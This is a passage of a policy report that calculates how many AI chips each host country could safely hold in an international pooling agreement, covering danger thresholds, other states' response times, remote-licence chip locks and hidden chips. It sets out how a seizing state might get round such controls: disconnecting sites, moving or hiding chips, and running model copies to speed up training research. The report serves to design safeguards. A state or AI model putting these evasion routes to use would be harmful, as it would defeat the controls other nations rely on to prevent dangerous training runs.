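MIRI's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP addresses this problem. It is very strict relative to the largest models, at one five-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Yet MIRI concedes that researchers know much less about the effect of compute in later training than in the first stage, so even this limit is a guess. The laws address the problem less fully. California counts fine-tuning towards its 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, but Epoch AI reports that early discussions in the EU suggested regulators would not treat a fine-tuned model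 separately unless the change significantly altered its risk.

If existing weights already provide nine tenths of the training compute a dangerous model requires, a cap calculated for training from scratch is ten times too high. The right cap also depends on models that the agreement may not control. If a developer publishes a stronger model, or a thief leaks one, every host gets closer to a dangerous model without adding any chips.

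The MIRI figure is therefore a more plausible basis for a cap when applied to further training of an existing model than to training from scratch. With present methods, a new model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would not be dangerous, but the same amount of well-chosen further training on one of the best models of 2026 might produce one that is. Outsiders cannot rule this out, because the leading companies publish few of their results on further training.

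### Running copies of a model to do research

A seizer could also delay training and first use the chips to run thousands of copies of an existing model, which would research better training methods. If they found one, a dangerous run would take fewer FLOP, and the seizer could then switch the chips to training.

A rough calculation, which is this report's own, shows how large the staff might be. To write one token, meaning a word or part of a word, a model performs about two FLOP for every weight it uses. Suppose that it uses a trillion weights per token, that the chips run at 10% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, and that each copy writes 50 tokens a second. Then 10,000 H100-equivalents could run

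(10,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1) ÷ (2 × 10¹² × 50) ≈ 20,000 copies

at the same time, day and night. Developers keep the sizes of their models secret, so the real number could be several times higher or lower.

It is hard to say how fast 20,000 copies would make progress. They would also need chips for experiments, and those chips could not run copies at the same time. Small experiments can also mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help mainly in large runs. In an example with invented numbers, a new model design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

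Davidson asks whether such methods would prevent AI systems from improving rapidly through software research alone, and guesses that the effect is small for AI companies. A host with few chips is at a disadvantage to a leading company because it does not have the chips to run the large experiments that show which methods are worth using. A cap would therefore slow this kind of research, though nobody can yet calculate by how much.

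A high training threshold can make a cap on chips too loose, because seized chips can also run AI models that make training more efficient. Suppose that danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP and that other states need three months to respond. A host with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need almost four months for the run at current efficiency. But the same chips could first run about 200,000 copies of a frontier model. If the copies doubled training efficiency within a month, the run would then take about 58 days, and the host would finish after about 88 days, just before other states could respond.

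The training threshold stops being the right measure once an existing model can do catastrophic harm just by being run, or can do most AI research itself. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement would then have to control running models as well as training them, which would require more invasive measures. A cap on a host's chips would have to limit how many copies of the model the host could run, and the safe number might be very small. Keeping the weights of the strongest models off the host's territory would then matter more than reducing its chips, provided that nobody had published them.

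AI may be getting close to that point. In its explanation of the thresholds, MIRI thought it plausible that AI systems could do frontier AI research on their own within a couple of years, and noted that OpenAI was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month, though that figure doesn't measure results. Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work range from about twofold to fourfold, but such estimates are unreliable. Lorica argues that the share of model development done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. States that pooled their chips would have a particular reason to track that share, because a cap based on training gives less protection as the share rises.

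### Choosing a number under uncertainty

The caps calculated later in this report use four values for the danger threshold: 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Each is the amount of training compute a seizer would still need if it started from the best weights it could obtain. The highest value fits the view that a seizer would have to train a new model about as large as the biggest of 2026, and the lowest fits the view that existing models need relatively little further training to become dangerous. These thresholds apply only to training, so they don't cover the case where running copies of a model the seizer already has would be dangerous enough.

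To choose between them, negotiators have to decide how large a chance they will accept that the true threshold is lower than the one they use. An adviser can help by giving a best guess, which is as likely to be too high as too low, and a spread around it. If the adviser's uncertainty follows a bell curve in powers of ten, these two numbers determine the chance of a lower threshold. The next table shows that chance for three advisers, whose opinions are invented for illustration. A spread of 1 means the adviser is about two-thirds confident of being within a factor of 10 of the truth, and a spread of 1.5 means the same confidence of being within a factor of about 30.

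| Threshold used for the cap | Best guess 10²⁷, spread 1 | Best guess 10²⁷, spread 1.5 | Best guess 10²⁶, spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16% | 25% | 50% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2% | 9% | 25% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.1% | 2% | 9% |

Negotiators who used the best guess would have an even chance of setting the cap too high. If they want to be safer, the spread matters a great deal. With a best guess of 10²⁷ FLOP and an accepted chance of 1%, they should use about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the spread is 1, but only 3 × 10²³ if it is 1.5. The greater uncertainty alone makes the threshold about 15 times lower. MIRI's argument from ignorance is right to this extent, but it yields a number only after somebody has stated how uncertain they are and how much risk they will take.

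The chance in the table matters only if a host seizes its chips. If the parties put the chance of a seizure at 5% over the life of the agreement, and accept a 10% chance that the threshold is lower than they assumed, the overall risk is about 0.5%. It could be higher in practice, since a host that believed the cap was too loose would have more reason to seize the chips. Scher and colleagues observe that governments already take strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely than a 10% risk, and far less deadly than human extinction. To reduce the overall risk to 0.05%, which is one two-hundredth of 10%, the parties could accept only a 1% chance that the threshold is lower. In the table, only 10²⁴ FLOP meets that standard, and only for the most confident of the three advisers.

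## How long a seizer has: start-up delay and the response of other states

To turn a danger threshold into a cap, negotiators also need to estimate the working time, which is the response time minus the start-up delay. Both are hard to estimate because no state seems to have ever seized a large AI data centre. The evidence has to come from other international crises and from engineers' work on chips that need permission to run.

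### From the alarm to the response

Other states would probably learn of a seizure within hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes cameras in data centres, mainly to check that declared chips stay where they are. A camera failure does not prove a seizure, but an agreement can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that nuclear non-proliferation works this way.

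Warning might come even earlier, because a host that wanted to start training quickly would have to recruit engineers and prepare software beforehand, and some of them might talk. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need relatively little preparation, whereas states could probably get around monitoring devices in or near the chips until researchers improve them. How well the programmes and interviews worked would depend on how many people knew of the plan and how loyal they were.

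Working out what had happened could take longer. Brookings points out that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations. A seizure could therefore begin with a court order or a safety inspection, and the host could promise for days that inspectors would soon be let back in. An agreement can shorten this stage by setting a deadline, for example by counting a site as seized if inspectors have not regained access within 48 hours, whatever the host's explanation.

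Deciding how to respond would probably take longest. American analysts identified Soviet missiles in aerial photographs of Cuba on 15 October 1962, and President Kennedy announced a naval blockade seven days later. Only one government had to decide, and it chose a measure short of an attack. After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions within four days, but the coalition's bombing campaign began only on 17 January 1991, 168 days after the invasion. Almost six years passed between Iran's first breach of the 2015 nuclear deal and the bombing of its nuclear sites.

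A response to a chip seizure would probably fall between the first and last of these. The 1991 coalition spent much of its 168 days moving several hundred thousand troops to the Gulf, which would not be necessary to disable a few buildings. Iran's breach grew in small steps, none of which forced a decision. Seizing a data centre would be as sudden as the invasion of Kuwait, but governments might find it harder to believe that a training run justified war.

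A government whose forces are ready can act very quickly once it decides to. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf one day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader. Iran was already at war and had drones within range. A coalition that still had to find bases, study the site and plan for the staff inside would need weeks.

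### Sanctions, sabotage and strikes

Governments often begin with sanctions, but these would hardly slow a training run that takes a few months. The seizer already has the chips and needs new ones only as the old ones fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only about 9% of its chips a year at that rate. A seizer without access to spare parts could take them from broken machines. Sanctions might still persuade the host's government to back down, but the seizer keeps training while other states wait to find out.

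Sabotage could work sooner. Brookings notes that disabling the cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Saboteurs could also try to corrupt the training itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, suggests that large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage. But it does not settle which methods countries would use or whether sabotage would work more than once, and warns that governments may be too slow to develop the methods in time. A seizer could limit the damage by disconnecting the site from outside networks and by regularly saving copies of the model, so that each interruption would lose only the work done since the last copy.

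A military strike is the surest way to stop chips at a known location, and the war in Iran gave the first evidence of how a strike affects a commercial data centre. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three sites belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to Fortune (2026), AWS said that two sites in the United Arab Emirates were hit directly and that a drone landed near a third, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

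Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reports that almost two months after the attack, AWS still expected restoration to take several months. In mid-September AWS announced that it could not recover some of what it had lost. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, describes the Bahrain region as effectively offline. In the Emirates, AWS could not recover the data in one of its three zones, each a separate group of data centres. AWS was replacing the damaged equipment and gave no date for restoring services.

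A small number of drones thus put Amazon data centres out of action for more than six months, even though Amazon is one of the world's richest companies. A seizer might repair a site faster than Amazon, which could move its customers elsewhere and had little reason to rush engineers into a war zone. Amazon has not published how many processors survived, which matters because a seizer could move working chips to another building. A strike on power and cooling would stop the training run, but to end the threat other states would have to destroy the chips or prevent their removal.

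A host could make a strike harder by reinforcing the building, putting it underground or surrounding it with air defences. Brookings considers such measures costly and possibly unreliable against sustained attacks by cheap drones. Negotiators could still ban fortification at pooled sites so that a host could not use it to lengthen other states' response time.

### Would other states carry out the threat?

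The debate over whether states would attack each other's data centres focuses on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state tries to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, starting with espionage and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They say they are not calling for attacks, and argue that AI projects are so vulnerable that the threat alone could deter states from starting dangerous ones. They also think shielding data centres is infeasible, and the Gulf attacks give that view some support.

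*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that, as with nuclear weapons, there may always be someone who does not. It also predicts that any such deterrence will be temporary, because chips and algorithms will keep improving. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that deterrence needs clear red lines that others can monitor, as well as the ability and the will to carry out the threat.

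An agreement to pool chips would meet some of these conditions better than MAIM does in general. Under MAIM, rivals have to judge from outside whether another country's AI project has become too dangerous. A treaty could make seizing a pooled site the red line, and every member would have agreed to it in advance. Members would also know where each site is.

Members might still be unwilling to act, and their willingness would depend heavily on the host. Within weeks, they might attack a data centre in a small country without powerful allies. They would be much less willing to bomb one in the United States or China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The same agreement could therefore lead to a quick response against one host but no reliable response against another. Some proposals are meant to avoid this problem. Plan A would place chips within a rival's reach, and the research group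 Forethought has suggested kill switches shared by several countries.

### Locks that need outside permission

A chip lock could stop seized chips without any attack. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each future AI chip. Each circuit controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work and has an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. Adding to the allowance requires a licence digitally signed by an outside authority. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks the part it controls and the chip no longer works properly. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1% of a chip like the H100.

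With this design, other states don't have to reach the chips to stop them. The authority can stop issuing licences, whereas an "off" signal may not reach a machine that the host has disconnected from the internet. Petrie suggests that each licence could last for days, so that a network failure would not interrupt lawful work. The allowance also starts at zero whenever a chip is switched on, so a chip that has lost power needs a new licence to resume work.

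Even a short licence can leave a large host with a lot of computing power. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 100,000 H100s with one week left on their licences could still perform

100,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 604,800 seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That would exceed two of the four danger thresholds used for the caps. The licence therefore has to be shorter than the start-up delay, so that it runs out before the seizer can begin. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licences that set a limit in FLOP instead of days, which would let negotiators control the remaining compute directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also reviews a milder scheme in which an expired licence slows a chip to 1% of normal speed. A host with 100,000 H100s would then have the equivalent of 1,000.

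The voting rules for licences matter as much as their length. Petrie would require several independent parties to issue them together, so that a thief could not unlock the chips by stealing one party's key. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action, to prevent abuse. But if withholding a licence requires unanimity among members, the host can veto the decision, which is the problem Baruch saw in 1946. If renewal requires unanimity, any member can shut down everyone's chips over an unrelated dispute. One compromise is to renew licences by majority vote, provided that a host and its allies cannot form a majority by themselves.

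Many governments may refuse to let outsiders disable their chips. Ansari considers politics the main obstacle to remote disablement, because whoever controlled it would have leverage over every country that depended on the chips. Rivals would also worry about hidden flaws in each other's locks. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each build a security processor to the same specification. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed.

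### How ready the locks are

These locks are not yet available. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that built-in off-switches were technically plausible but had no working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If the work had started that month, the locks would be in wide use between late 2031 and early 2034. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a shorter timeline for a separate security processor, which engineers could probably design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips. Pooling would make it easier to add, because the engineers would know where the chips were.

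It is also unclear whether a lock would withstand a government's attempts to break it. Petrie designed the off-switch mainly against a secret non-state project with about a billion dollars, and treats a state that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession as a more ambitious case. A host that seized chips and tried to unlock them would be such a state. Ansari argues that the hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because making tampering impossible is too high a standard. Revealing it would help against secret cheating, but everyone would already know about an open seizure. Until someone has tested a lock against a state's best engineers, it is safer to assume that it would only delay a seizer than that it would stop one permanently.

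Companies and lawmakers have so far put more effort into tracking chips than into shutting them off. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced closer oversight of how customers buy, deploy and access its technology. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States will have to use one of Nvidia's monitoring tools. *NVIDIA เตรียมปรับข้อบังคับชิป พร้อมติดตามตำแหน่งจากระยะไกล* (Post Today, 2026) reports that Nvidia is also preparing a remote shut-off system. That would reverse the company's call for "No kill switches", quoted in *The Chip Security Act* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund).

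The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to be able to check where the chips are. Its text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the chip industry's trade association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but that a congressman who supports the bill recalls Nvidia's representatives saying privately that they could track the chips. Congress may add the bill to its annual defence legislation. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip measures on 3 December. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the government would have up to a year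 after enactment to impose the tracking requirement.

### What else would delay the seizer

Without working locks, the start-up delay depends mostly on how well the seizer has prepared. Training data would cause little delay. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes of text at four bytes per token, which fits on a few large hard drives. The host usually controls the grid, so the power would stay on unless somebody attacked the grid. Training software is freely available, but engineers would have to adapt it to the seized machines and test it. This could take weeks if the operator's staff had left and the host had nobody with experience of a large cluster.

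Encryption could keep a seizer from using the models stored on the site. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes encrypting a model's weights so that only particular devices can read them. But the host might have seized those same devices, so the encryption would help only if they also needed a current licence.

The departing staff could try to make the site harder to use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an emergency shutdown in which the operator disconnects the data centre from its main and backup power, or unplugs particular servers. A host could reverse this within hours or days. But with Petrie's lock, a power cut would set every chip's allowance to zero, and the host could not restore it. The staff could also erase the software that runs the cluster, which would delay an unprepared seizer more than a prepared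 one.

A host chooses when to seize the chips, so it can first hire engineers, test its software on a small lawful cluster and copy a published model. Whoever sets a cap should assume the host has done all this, even though a host with no plan might need months to start training. In the cases below, the host takes 14 days to take control of the site, install its software and fix the first faults. This figure is a guess, and no experiment supports it.

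### If the chips leave the building

The timeline so far assumes that the chips stay at a known address. Brookings notes that chips such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle, although others, such as Cerebras's very large WSE-3, are much harder to steal. A standard server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so a site with 10,000 H100s holds about 160 tonnes of servers, or roughly eight 20-tonne lorry loads. A host with enough workers could probably clear the site within days, long before most coalitions could decide to strike it.

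Moving the chips would lengthen the start-up delay, because the seizer would need another building with enough power and cooling. A careful host might build one in advance or spread the chips over several smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, and a seizer using this method would probably train somewhat more slowly.

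The extra delay would be small compared with the time the seizer could gain, because other states would have to find the chips before they could stop the training. At the same assumed speed, 10,000 hidden H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year and pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. A cap based on a 30-day working time would offer little protection against a host that could hide its chips for years.

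Other states searching for the chips would know how many were missing, and satellites might have seen the lorries leave. Aarne and Petrie recommend a registry of chips and data centres and expect intelligence agencies to search for diverted devices. But a lock of Petrie's type would help most, since chips that had been unplugged and moved would need new licences to work again. Until such locks exist, responding states may first need to keep the chips in the building, even if stopping the training run takes longer. If members can't expect to do that, they should base the cap on how long they would need to find the chips.

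### Three cases for working time

The caps in the next section use working times of 30, 90 and 365 days. All three cases assume a prepared host, chips without working locks and no removal. The length of each stage is this report's own assumption.

| Stage | Fast response | Moderate response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the seizure and establishing who is responsible | 2 days | 7 days | 14 days |
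| Deciding what to do | 12 days | 37 days | 275 days |
| Stopping the chips | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| **Response time** | **44 days** | **104 days** | **379 days** |
| Start-up delay | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| **Working time** | **30 days** | **90 days** | **365 days** |

In the fast case, the members have agreed in advance what counts as a seizure and how they will respond. They have forces or saboteurs ready, and the host cannot retaliate severely. In the moderate case, they have no such plan and need about five weeks to agree on one and two months to carry it out. In the slow case, they try sanctions and negotiations for most of a year before using sabotage or force. None of the cases fits a nuclear-armed host that nobody is willing to attack.

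The Kuwait crisis suggests that even the moderate case would be hard to meet. A coalition that took 168 days to act would leave the seizer 154 days of working time. Negotiators who use 90 days therefore assume that members will act considerably faster than they did in 1990, and those who use 30 days need evidence that plans and forces are already in place.

A longer start-up delay helps much more when other states respond quickly. If better security doubled the delay to 28 days, the working time would fall from 30 days to 16 in the fast case, and a host could safely hold almost twice as many chips. In the slow case, it would fall from 365 days to 351, which would raise the cap by only 4%.

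If the start-up delay is longer than other states need to stop the chips, the threat of a training run on seized chips sets no limit on how many a host may hold. Suppose a lock kept the host from using the chips for 60 days, and everything else was ready by then. In the fast case, other states would stop the chips after 44 days, before any training had begun. In the slow case, the host would still have 319 days to train.

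## Calculating the host cap and the number of hosts

This report calculates the cap with a formula that regulators already use to estimate the size of a training run. In the reference case, a host could hold about 325,000 H100-equivalents, and a pool of 20 million would need 62 hosts. These figures and the other caps below are this report's own calculations, and they change greatly with the inputs.

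### The formula

The EU AI Act requires developers to estimate the training compute of large models. The European Commission (2025) tells them how to do it from their hardware: multiply the number of chips by the time they run, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation. One of the Commission's examples is a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. With a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, its training compute was

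370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

For seized chips, the time that matters is the working time. The most training a host could do is therefore

chips × speed per chip × utilisation × working time.

The seizure fails if this total stays below the danger threshold. Setting the two equal and solving for the number of chips gives the most that a host could safely control. Some of those chips may be outside the pool, in hidden clusters or in clusters too small for the agreement to cover, and the host could add them to the run. The host cap is what remains for pooled chips:

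host cap = danger threshold ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × working time) − chips the host controls outside the pool.

If every host has the same cap, the number of hosts follows directly:

minimum number of hosts = pool size ÷ host cap, rounded up.

The closest published calculation is in an appendix to the MIRI draft, where Scher and colleagues list how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A single H100, for example, would need about 32 years. Setting a cap requires the reverse calculation, from a given time to a number of chips.

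### The reference case

The reference case uses a danger threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest of the four values chosen earlier. It assumes a moderate response, which allows 90 days of working time. Each H100-equivalent has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and runs at 40% utilisation. The host has no chips outside the pool.

One chip then does 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so each chip contributes about 3.08 × 10²¹ FLOP before other states stop it. The cap is

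10²⁷ ÷ (3.08 × 10²¹) ≈ 325,000 H100-equivalents.

The illustrative pool of 20 million is about the size of the world total that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* quotes from Epoch AI. Dividing the pool by the cap gives 61.6, so it needs at least 62 hosts, each holding no more than 1.6% of the pool.

A host at the cap would have far fewer than 325,000 physical chips if the chips were recent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the 16-bit peak of the Nvidia B300 chips used as 2,250 trillion FLOP per second, or about 2.3 H100-equivalents each. About 143,000 of those chips would fill the allowance, so inspectors have to record the model of every chip as well as the number of chips.

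These results are approximate. The Commission allows errors of up to 30% in developers' estimates of their own training runs, even though those developers know their chips and software well. An error of 30% in either direction would put the cap between 227,000 and 422,000 chips, and the number of hosts between 48 and 88.

### Lower thresholds

The cap is proportional to the danger threshold, so dividing the threshold by ten divides the cap by ten and multiplies the number of hosts by ten. All other inputs in this table are the same as in the reference case.

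| Danger threshold | Host cap (H100-equivalents) | Hosts needed for a pool of 20 million | Largest pool with 20 hosts | Largest pool with 191 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 | 62 | 6.5 million | 62 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | 616 | 650,000 | 6.2 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | 6,159 | 65,000 | 620,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 | about 61,600 | 6,500 | 62,000 |

The last column uses 191 hosts because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and few treaties have more. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a pool of 20 million chips would need more than three times as many hosts as there are states, so no way of sharing out the chips would make that pool safe. The parties would have to shrink the pool, respond faster or accept the risk.

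If the cap is set to prevent a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, each host may hold only 325 H100-equivalents, which is barely enough for a useful data centre. Nvidia sells its recent chips in racks of 72. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives 2,500 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, so one rack counts as about 180 H100-equivalents and a country could not hold two.

### Percentage shares and willing hosts

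A cap set as a fixed share of the pool can become unsafe as the pool grows. Negotiators may still find shares easier to agree on than numbers of chips, since a share sounds fair and doesn't need revising each time a factory delivers more. The 1.6% limit in the reference case is safe only because 1.6% of 20 million is about 325,000 H100-equivalents. If the pool doubled and each host kept its share, a host would have 650,000 and could finish the dangerous run in 45 days, half the time other states need. If the pool grew to 200 million, with 62 equal hosts, each could finish in nine days.

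Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the risk from hidden chips comes from their absolute number and not only from their proportion of the world's stock. A treaty that limits each host's share of the pool therefore has to limit the size of the pool as well. If the treaty instead limits the number of chips per host, the pool can grow only as new hosts join, and a pool of 40 million chips would need 124 hosts.

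The number of willing hosts thus limits the size of the pool. With the reference case's inputs, 20 hosts could hold at most 6.5 million H100-equivalents in total. The owners of the other 13.5 million would have to destroy those chips or find more hosts.

Countries might have good reasons to volunteer. In Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, other countries agree to follow the rules in exchange for benefits that include data centres on their territory. But a host has to admit foreign inspectors and accept that other members may attack the site if its government seizes it. At the 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten report, a host at the cap would also need about 325 megawatts of electricity, more than the grids of some small countries can supply. If some hosts cannot fill their allowance, more hosts are needed to hold the remaining chips, so 62 is a minimum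 even if every country in the group is willing.

### Chips outside the pool

Hidden chips matter because a host could add them to a seized cluster. Plan A estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, finding the big data centres by their size and power use and the rest mostly through chip companies' sales records. Astral Codex Ten applies this percentage to each country's own chips, so a country determined to cheat could hide 1.5% of its stock.

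For a country with several million chips, 1.5% is tens of thousands of chips. ChinaTalk estimates China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. This includes computing power that Chinese companies use remotely through the cloud, so the number of chips on Chinese soil is probably lower. A country with 2.8 million chips could hide 42,000, which would lower the reference cap from 325,000 to about 283,000. At the low and high ends of ChinaTalk's range, the cap would be about 298,000 and 253,000, respectively.

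A deduction of this size is manageable at 10²⁷ FLOP but not at 10²⁶, where the hidden chips exceed the whole allowance of about 32,500. The country could not safely host any pooled chips until inspectors had tracked at least 98.8% of its stock, which is slightly above Plan A's estimate.

The estimate may be too optimistic for a country that has imported many chips illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, a range about four times as wide as the reference cap. The median estimate is 660,000. Sales records are least reliable for these smuggled chips. Even if inspectors found every chip that China had bought legally or made itself, they would also have to find about 94% of the 660,000 smuggled ones to leave only 42,000 hidden. If they missed half, the remaining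 330,000 would use up the country's whole allowance.

The result also depends on who holds the untracked chips. If one country had collected all the untracked 1.5% of a world stock of 20 million, it would have 300,000, and its cap would be about 25,000.

Small clusters can also use up the allowance without anyone breaking the rules. A government that seized the pool could requisition the clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. It would have to collect over 20,000 of them to reach the allowance at 10²⁷ FLOP, which is unrealistic, but only 21 at 10²⁴ FLOP. The exemption is therefore incompatible with the strictest cap in any country with more than a few well-equipped laboratories.

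Subtracting hidden chips one for one is also too generous to the host. It assumes that they train only during the 90 days of working time, like the seized ones. In fact a host could start its run in secret on the hidden chips, seize the pool later to speed it up, and carry on with the hidden chips after other states had destroyed the rest. A fairer deduction is

hidden chips × (time the hidden chips train ÷ working time).

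If the 42,000 hidden chips train for a year before the seizure and for the 90 days after start-up, they work about five times as long as the seized chips, so each lowers the cap by about five chips. The deduction rises to 212,000 and the cap falls to about 112,000. After about 23 months, the hidden chips would complete 10²⁷ FLOP on their own, and no cap could prevent the run. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is harder than completing one run of this size.

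Hidden chips could also let the host finish a run that other states had interrupted. If other states stopped the seized chips when the run was 90% complete, and the host had kept a copy of the model, its 42,000 hidden chips could do the remaining 10% in 70 days. A cap works best when the parties are confident that few chips are hidden. Seizing the pool should therefore also trigger an immediate search for the rest of the host's chips.

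### How fast seized chips would train

The reference case assumes 40% utilisation, close to the target of more than 40% that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends to developers. The guide also explains why large runs often miss this target. Chips have to exchange results, which adds an overhead of about 10–15% with only 64 chips. When a model is too big for one chip, engineers can split it into stages on different chips, but the later stages wait at the start of each batch and the earlier ones wait at the end. Splitting a model into four stages wastes about 15–25% of the time. On a cluster of 512 chips, assigning machines to a job at random can also make it two to three times slower, because too much data has to cross the network.

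Recent measurements of utilisation are well below 40%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% when training ran steadily and 18% over the whole run, which was lower because the software needed time to get back to full speed after each restart. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, where the software saved memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again when needed. Utilisation was 33% with this repeated work included and 26% without it. The lower figure is the right one for a cap, because repeated work adds nothing to the model. The European Commission also leaves it out of training compute.

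At 18% utilisation, the cap would be about 722,000 instead of 325,000. Setting it that high would be risky. A seizer with borrowed staff and unfamiliar machines might well do worse than Beam's developers, but one that had prepared for months and hired experienced engineers could do much better. If the parties assumed 20% and the seizer achieved 40%, it would finish in 45 days. It is more cautious to assume the best utilisation a well-prepared seizer could reach. The European Commission's examples use 50%, which would give a cap of about 260,000.

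Lower-precision arithmetic is a bigger threat to the cap. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic and published how it did so. The Commission would count each 8-bit operation in full, as would Scher and colleagues. The H100 performs these operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the cap halves to about 162,000 chips at 40% utilisation. At 50% utilisation, the figure used in the MIRI draft's calculation for 16 chips, the cap would be 130,000.

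Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* implies an even higher speed. It calculates that a national project with 27 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. That is 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each H100-equivalent, about 30% above the H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, so the estimate seems to assume a lower precision. If a seizer could train that fast, the cap would be only 100,000.

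Engineers have begun to train with 4-bit numbers too. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* expresses the useful work of such training as a percentage of the chip's 16-bit peak and notes that it can exceed 100%. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia's newer chips do.

The usual unit of capacity, the H100-equivalent, does not reflect how much faster some chips run at lower precision. Scher and colleagues define it by a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles, so a chip that runs four times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit gets the same score for both. Two hosts with equal capacity on paper could therefore train at different speeds if only one had chips with 4-bit circuits. Negotiators could avoid this by rating each chip at its speed in the lowest precision that anyone has used to train a large model.

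The reference case is therefore a middling estimate, since it assumes fairly high utilisation but a rather slow kind of arithmetic. An H100 running 8-bit arithmetic at 20% utilisation would deliver the same 3.96 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which a seizer with modern software and mediocre engineers might achieve.

### Different working times for different hosts

The cap is inversely proportional to the working time. If the fast response allows 30 days, a host could hold about 974,000 H100-equivalents and the pool would need 21 hosts. If the slow response allows 365 days, the cap would be about 80,000 and the pool would need 250 hosts, again more than there are states.

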